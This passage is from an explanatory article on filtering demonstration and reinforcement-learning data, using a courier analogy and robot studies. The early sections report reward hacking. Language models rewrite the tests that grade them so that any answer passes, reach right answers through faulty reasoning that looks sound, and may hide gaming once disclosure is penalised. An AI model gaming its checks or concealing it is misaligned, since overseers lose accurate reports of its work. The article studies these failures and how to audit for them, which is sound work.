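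Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a more ordinary failure, in which a few cheating attempts pass the filter. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, and it could edit both its solution and the program that tested it. They collected 16,000 attempts by o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test to accept any solution.

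Models trained on this set hardly cheated at first. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Several began cheating within 100 training steps, and one cheated on 96% of problems by the end. That model used the same cheat as the examples, rewriting the test, while a model that began cheating without examples changed the target number instead. When the 96% model was trained without the earlier examples, it learned to solve the problems honestly. But some models did not start cheating much even with the examples, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated.

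Khalifa and colleagues held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats. Models trained with 5% cheats started cheating later than those trained with 10% or 20%. In two of the three models, cheating also levelled off lower, at about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% for the larger shares. Removing cheats is therefore worthwhile, though the experiment with honest answers suggests it may not be enough.

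### Rating the method as well

The obvious remedy is to rate how the model reached its answer. Mang and colleagues trained a second model to score whole solutions against a marking scheme written for each problem, then used its scores as the reward. They gave the resulting model 1,024 attempts at each of a set of competition problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The model solved 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for a model rewarded only for its final answers. Miracle steps fell by 71%.

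The remedy was incomplete. The second model solved about 84% of the problems when right answers counted regardless of the reasoning, but on roughly a fifth of them, every right answer still came from faulty reasoning.

Rating the method can also take a lot of time and computation. A computer can compare two final answers instantly, but the mathematics examples in DeepSeek's training set average about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. If a person needed 20 minutes to check one, checking them all would take about 66 years of full-time work. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with having a model score each step instead: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and the model in training learns to exploit the scorer. DeepSeek decided that the benefits didn't justify the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning.

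For some questions that simple rules couldn't check, DeepSeek used a model as a judge. Under its sample instructions, an answer is correct only if both its reasoning and its conclusion match a reference. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or had long paragraphs. This filter makes the reasoning easier to read, but it can keep neat arguments that are wrong.

A more serious risk is that the model learns to look as if it reasons properly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that genuine reasoning and a convincing imitation of it earn the same reward if the scorer rewards reasoning that looks plausible. Scoring every step doesn't remove the problem, because each step can look right without contributing to the answer.

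Suppose 60% of a model's correct answers come from sound reasoning, 30% from visibly faulty reasoning and 10% from faulty reasoning that looks sound. A reviewer accepts 95% of the first group, 20% of the second and 90% of the third, and the company applies the same filter to each new model's answers.

| Rounds of filtering | Sound | Visibly faulty | Faulty but looks sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
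| 1 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.02% | 11% |

The review is worth having because it cuts faulty reasoning from 40% to 11% of the answers. But after five rounds, nearly all the remaining faults are ones the reviewer can't see, and further rounds with the same reviewer remove them very slowly. The figures in the table also hold only if the model never gets better at disguising its faults. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites evidence that penalising a model for disclosing such behaviour can lead it to hide the behaviour instead. For this reason, ariana_azarbal and colleagues are wary of penalising reasoning that mentions gaming the tests, even though their own experiment seems to suggest that fix.

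Companies that filter old recordings of drivers have an advantage because the drivers didn't know how a reviewer would later judge their methods, so they had no reason to disguise them. The companies lose this advantage if they start paying drivers by the reviewer's standard or repeatedly apply it to the clone's own trips.

A reviewer can misjudge which part of a method matters even when the recordings are genuine. Careful drivers slow down at a crossing to look for pedestrians, and a reviewer can easily credit them for slowing down. If most of the crossings in the recordings are empty, the van could learn to slow down at every crossing without learning to stop for someone who steps out.

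## Auditing the filter before and after training

Reviewers can't filter out a fault they can't see, however many rounds the company runs, so an audit needs measurements that the filter didn't use. The company can take some of them before training, when mistakes are easier to fix, and the rest afterward by test-driving the finished policy.

### Before training

Suppose a courier company has 1,000 recorded trips and plans to keep the 500 with the best customer ratings. Before looking at which trips passed, someone writes down the intended goal, such as delivering on time, legally and safely. Beside each part, they note whether a customer could have seen it and what else could measure it. Customers know when a parcel arrived, but only the log records the van's speed between stops. The list should come first because it is easy to forget part of the goal once the kept trips look good.

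The company then measures every item on the list in both halves of the data. This table uses invented numbers.

| Measure | All 1,000 trips | 500 kept | 500 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Parcels on time | 90% | 94% | 86% |
| Trips entirely within the speed limit | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Trips through the old town | 30% | 22% | 38% |
| Trips with an emergency stop | 2.0% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

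Filtering improves ratings and punctuality but lowers the share of trips within the speed limit from 60% to 50%. This drop is very unlikely to be chance, since the 20-point gap between kept and discarded trips is more than six times the typical random difference between two groups of 500. The filter keeps only four of the 20 trips with an emergency stop. If emergency stops were unrelated to ratings, it would keep four or fewer less than 1% of the time.

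The filter also removes trips through the slow old town, so some of the change in speeding could come from a change in roads. Suppose 80% of old-town trips and 51% of the others stay within the limit. Having fewer old-town trips would then lower the overall share within the limit only to 58%. The rest of the fall must come from faster trips getting better ratings on the same kinds of road, and a van would learn that preference.

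Next, the company could draw 50 kept and 50 discarded trips at random, hide the customers' ratings, and ask driving instructors to judge the footage. If the instructors approve of 30 of the kept trips and 36 of the discarded ones, the difference could be chance, but the filter clearly isn't selecting strongly for what instructors call good driving. A second instructor should judge the same trips to show how much instructors disagree.

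Finally, someone watches the discarded trips that the instructors liked best and the kept trips that they liked least. The first group may include a good emergency stop that made a parcel late, and the second may include bad driving that still earned a high rating. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) gives a similar example from AI models that write software. The recorded runs used for training had all produced programs that passed every test, but some still badly damaged the model that learned from them. In those runs, the agent had kept reading files in small pieces for dozens of steps. A simple rule now removes any run that repeats the same action three times in a row or reads files 20 times in a row.

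Inspection can also show that a rejected recording needs correction rather than deletion. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looked for recordings in which the robot's actions did not match the written instruction. A policy trained on all the data succeeded 73.8% of the time. Deleting the flagged recordings raised this to 78.8%, and keeping them with corrected instructions raised it to 90.0%.

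### After training

The company should train three vans: one on all 1,000 trips, one on 500 trips drawn at random, and one on the 500 trips the filter kept. The performance gap between the first two measures the effect of having less data, and the gap between the last two measures the effect of choosing trips with the filter instead of at random.

An experiment on a real robot arm shows why both comparisons matter. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, scored 200 recordings of a block-pushing task by how smoothly the arm moved. A policy trained on all 200 succeeded 68% of the time. Policies trained on 100 random recordings averaged 59%, and policies trained on the 100 smoothest reached 88% or 84%, depending on which of two smoothness scores chose the recordings. Halving the data at random therefore lowered success by 9 points, while choosing the smoothest half instead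 of a random half raised it by 29 or 25. Each policy made only 25 attempts, so the difference between 22 successes for the best filtered policy and 17 for the one trained on all the data could be luck. The lead over random selection is more convincing because the 59% is an average over three random subsets.

Suppose each van makes 400 test trips and the vans, in the order above, stay within the speed limit on 60%, 59% and 49% of them. The 10-point gap between the last two is about three times what chance would typically produce. The company then knows the extra speeding comes from the choice of trips. If it still wants to use customer ratings, it could keep the best-rated half of the 600 trips within the limit, which leaves 300 to learn from.

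Offline measurements are a poor substitute for testing how a policy drives. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a robot arm to move a chess king between named squares, and gave each simulated policy 1,000 attempts. The policy trained on 100 demonstrations predicted unseen recordings best early in training, when it never succeeded at the task. Its predictions then got much worse while its success rate rose to 10%. Another offline measure, the average error in the predicted movement, was 22 to 24 mm for policies whose success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

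The three vans also need the same training schedule. Engineers often shrink the size of training updates to zero at the end of a run. Kripner and Straka found that this step could raise success from 29% to 60%. If only one van's training included it, the resulting difference could easily hide any effect of the filter.

### Scores that find bad demonstrations without improving the policy

In the experiment with minor defects and dropped objects, Bedi tested seven automatic quality scores and trained every policy on 150 recordings, so no score could benefit from keeping more data. Five scores used only the robot's actions, and the other two also used the arm's path.

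For minor defects such as shaky movement, an action score based on statistical outliers ranked clean recordings above defective ones 97% of the time. The policy trained on the recordings it selected succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for clean data and 55.3% for unfiltered data. Another action score, based on the assumption that varied movement is a sign of quality, ranked the shaky recordings above the clean ones every time, and the resulting policy succeeded 41.3% of the time.

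None of the five action scores clearly helped with the structural defect, the dropped object. Only the two path-based scores detected it, and only one of them improved the policy much. The drop does appear in the actions, since opening the gripper is an action, but the action scores missed it because they reduced each recording to a few overall statistics. Bedi acknowledges choosing the two kinds of defect to separate the two kinds of score, so that choice partly determined the result.

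A follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), used a more realistic simulator in which an arm lifts a bowl onto a plate. Of the 80 recordings, 16 were clean. In the other 64, the arm dropped the bowl during the lift. Filtering by each score kept 60 recordings, and each policy made 30 attempts in each of three training runs.

| Score used to choose recordings | Ranks clean above defective | Policy's success |
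|---|---|---|
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 76% | 91.1% |
| Similarity to the average clean path | 64% | 90.0% |
| Steadiness of the actions | 28% | 77.8% |
| Smoothness | 45% | 63.3% |
| Distance to the nearest clean recordings | 71% | 58.9% |
| Gripper timing | 80% | 13.3% |
| Statistical outliers in the actions | 44% | 3.3% |
| None (all 80 recordings) | – | 3.3% |
| Perfect knowledge (16 clean recordings) | – | 93.3% |

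Gripper timing was the best detector but produced one of the worst policies. It selects recordings in which the gripper opens late, so it kept the ones where the arm held the bowl a little longer before dropping it.

At first, five of the scores seemed to detect the drop perfectly. But failed attempts ran for 500 steps and successful ones for about 325, so these scores could work just by measuring length. Bedi therefore cut every recording to 324 steps before calculating the scores in the table.

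The best results in the table are hard to explain. Any choice of 60 recordings includes at least 44 defective ones, so even the best filter lowered the share of drops only from 80% to 73%. Bedi suggests that the successful scores removed the most harmful recordings. That is possible, but such a large jump from such a small change should be replicated. Three of the scores also compared recordings with known clean examples, which a company may not have.

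A natural response is to score each part of a task separately, since a drop affects only the lift. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) tested this on three tasks, with five training runs each. One method applied a single score to the whole recording. A second applied one score within each of four phases and averaged the results. A third did the same, but used the score that seemed best for each phase.

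| Training data chosen by | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole recording | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| The same score in every phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| The best score for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |
| No filter | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |
| Clean recordings only | 93.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |

Choosing a score for each phase never gave the best average. Bedi attributes this to dilution. Three of the four phases contain no defect, so their scores are noise, and averaging gives the one informative phase only a quarter of the weight. Similarly, a courier company that averaged scores for loading, driving, parking and handover could miss dangerous driving.

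The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. On the second task, the phase method succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts in four training runs and never in the fifth, so its median result was the best of the three methods. The first two tasks also shared the same choice of score in three of the four phases, although Bedi says that the best score for a phase never carries over from one task to another. The experiment gives a reasonable basis for looking for one measure that tracks the fault, but it doesn't rule out scoring by phase when faults occur throughout a task.

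### Why smoothness helps in some studies

Several 2026 papers report clear gains from the kind of score that did badly in these tests. Kulkarni and colleagues selected recordings using two measures of smoothness. Spectral arc length measures how the arm's speed varies over time, and is worse for motion full of small hesitations. Envelope distance measures how far the arm strays from a smoothed copy of its own path. On a simulated two-armed task, a policy trained on the 50 best of 300 recordings by spectral arc length succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained on all 300. Selecting by envelope distance gave 46%. On a tool-hanging task, selecting by spectral arc length again did better than using all the data (71% against 63%), but selecting by envelope distance did worse (58%).

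Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, scored recordings by their spectral power, which they expected to be higher for jerky movement. Over eight combinations of task, dataset and input, deleting the worst-scoring half raised average success from 58% to 74%. Nearly all the gain came from recordings by untrained users. They also asked five older adults, most of them around 80, to teach a robot to open a microwave. Deleting 40% of each person's 15 to 20 recordings raised average success from 15% to 38%. They did not train policies on random subsets of equal size for comparison.

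It is less clear that this score measures smoothness. It adds up the power at every frequency, and by Parseval's theorem, that total depends only on the squared positions and the number of time steps. Unless the calculation corrects for length, a long recording gets a bad score however smooth it is.

Recording length explains much of the disagreement. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026), an independent researcher tested Kulkarni and colleagues' two scores on the robomimic recordings that Mandlekar and colleagues collected. Unskilled operators took 304 steps on average to put a can in a bin, and skilled ones took 143. Bassi compared the scores with jerk, a cruder measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. The first three columns of the table show how often each score ranked the better recording higher.

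| Score | Skilled above unskilled | The same, for recordings of similar length | Success above failure | Simple clone's success | Diffusion policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral arc length | 95% | 63% | 45% | 33.2% | not tested |
| Envelope distance | 56% | 36% | 38% | 24.0% | 9.2% |
| Jerk | 58% | 90% | 71% | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Length alone | 96% | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| Random half | – | – | – | 36.0% | 11.6% |
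| Successes only | – | – | – | 89.2% | 54.4% |

Recording duration was as good a measure of skill as spectral arc length, which had looked excellent. Among 40 recordings of similar duration, spectral arc length lost most of its advantage and jerk became the best score. The pattern was the same on a second task.

The last three columns use 3,900 machine-generated attempts, all 150 steps long, of which 18% succeeded. Each score kept half of them. Envelope distance tended to rate failures above successes, and its simple clone did significantly worse than one trained on a random half. Bassi found a likely reason in the recordings. Successful arms swept down to the can in one large movement that strayed far from the smoothed path, while failed arms hovered in place, opening and closing their grippers, and hardly strayed from it.

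The papers mostly address different questions. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failures. Among successful recordings by people, hesitation is a reasonable sign of low skill, but it is a weak sign of whether an attempt succeeded. A company could use smoothness to choose among couriers who all drove legally, but it shouldn't expect to identify illegal trips that way.

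The effect of filtering also depends on the type of policy. Filtering by jerk made no clear difference to the simple clone but nearly doubled the success of a diffusion policy, a network that builds a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. Kulkarni and colleagues also used diffusion policies, which may explain some of their better results, though envelope distance came last with both types of policy in Bassi's tests. Bassi had to rebuild that score from its published description, and small differences from the original could have affected the result. With five training runs, every score had seemed to harm the simple clone, but with ten, the harm was clear only for envelope distance.

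Scores based on a recording's estimated influence on the policy, like the one in Agia and colleagues' CUPID, also have mixed results. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports 86.7% success on a real robot for one such score, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative. But in Sojib and colleagues' tests, policies trained on CUPID's selections averaged 53% success, slightly worse than with no filter.

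### Measuring how far the filter moved the policy

Because relative improvement on the filter's own criterion equals the chi-squared distance between the new and old policies, the company can estimate that improvement before any test drive. Russo explains how. Train one policy on all the recordings and another on the kept ones. Set aside some successful recordings from training, and at each moment in them calculate the distance, which can be written as

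sum over actions of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

The audit adds these up over each recording, then averages the totals across recordings. The calculation has to use both policies' probabilities for every action. Using only the action the driver took would bias the result, because successful recordings already favour some actions.

If we treat each trip in the audit table as a single choice between speeding and staying within the limit, speeding rose from 40% to 50%, so the distance is 0.1² / 0.4 + 0.1² / 0.6, or about 0.042. The share of trips good enough to pass the filter should therefore rise by 4.2% of its original value, from 50% to 52.1%. Calculating the rise is attractive because confirming one this small by driving would take around 5,000 test trips for each van.

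A distance near zero means the filter did little, perhaps because the drivers' choices hardly affected the ratings or because nearly every trip passed, as with the filter that deleted only crashes. A larger distance means the filter changed behaviour, and the situations that contribute most to the distance are the ones to inspect first.

Neither result shows whether the change was good. The distance would also have been 0.042 if the filter had reduced speeding from 40% to 30%. Only the separate measurement of speed distinguishes that case from the actual one.

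Small samples can also create distance between the original and filtered policies when the filter had no effect. If a policy learns how often drivers choose each of five streets from 50 recordings, chance alone adds about (5 − 1) / 50, or 0.08, to the distance, which is twice the effect in the example. The policy trained on a random subset is a baseline here too. If it is as far from the original policy as the filtered policy is, the measurement can't show whether the filter had an effect. Russo leaves open how well the diagnostic works in large-scale training.

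### When the policy's own output becomes the next dataset

Once the van is on the road, the company can filter its trips and train the next version on them. In theory, a round carried out exactly never lowers the pass rate, but experiments with robots suggest that the gains can soon stop. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) ran 20 rounds of 20 attempts, adding each round's successes to the original expert demonstrations. The success rate rose at first and then levelled off.

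In the chess experiment, Kripner and Straka found no measurable gain from adding a policy's own successes to the training data. Their first policy learned from 10,000 demonstrations and succeeded 60% of the time. They had it attempt 10,000 more moves, then trained a new policy on the demonstrations plus the successes. Labelling moments by advantage, as in RECAP, didn't help either, though their version left out RECAP's human corrections and its earlier training with labels. One possible reason is that the trained policies' movements varied less than the demonstrators'. If a policy does nearly the same thing every time, success depends mostly on chance, and the successes the filter keeps differ little from the failures it removes.

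Repeating the filter is more dangerous when the rating favours the wrong behaviour. In the audit table, trips with speeding were 1.5 times as likely to pass as trips without it. If that ratio stays the same, speeding spreads as follows.

| Round | Trained only on the latest van's kept trips | Half kept trips, half original recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 48% |
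| 5 | 84% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Mixing in the original, unfiltered recordings stops the drift at 50%, which is still worse than the human drivers. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, proved a more general version of this result, in which users' tastes also drift towards whatever the model produces. Courier customers, for example, could get used to early parcels and begin to mark down a van that keeps to the speed limit. They showed that when a model trains only on its own selected output, a type of output with a large enough early advantage eventually replaces all the others. If every round includes enough outside data, the system settles at the same mixture wherever it started.

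Copying alone doesn't seem to cause this kind of runaway change. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them on their own unfiltered answers. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials, they grew substantially in only 12. Traits grew reliably when each round trained the latest model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. These results fit the filtering formula, since copying without selection shouldn't favour one behaviour over another.

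The growth mostly disappeared when Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the original model. A courier company could do the same, but this may help less with filtered cloning, because the latest van's trips already reflect earlier filters.

The company should repeat the audit in every round and compare each new van with the original drivers. Comparing it only with the previous van can miss slow changes, such as the increase in horn use, which couriers' customers liked and which rose by just three points in the first round. The audit's raters should be people whose ratings never enter the training data. The company should also check whether the trips with high ratings are still the ones that meet the intended goal. In all four realistic settings that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, including the traffic simulation, the proxy no longer tracked the intended goal once a learner had maximised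 it. If the ratings stop tracking the goal, the company should stop training on them, even if they are still rising.
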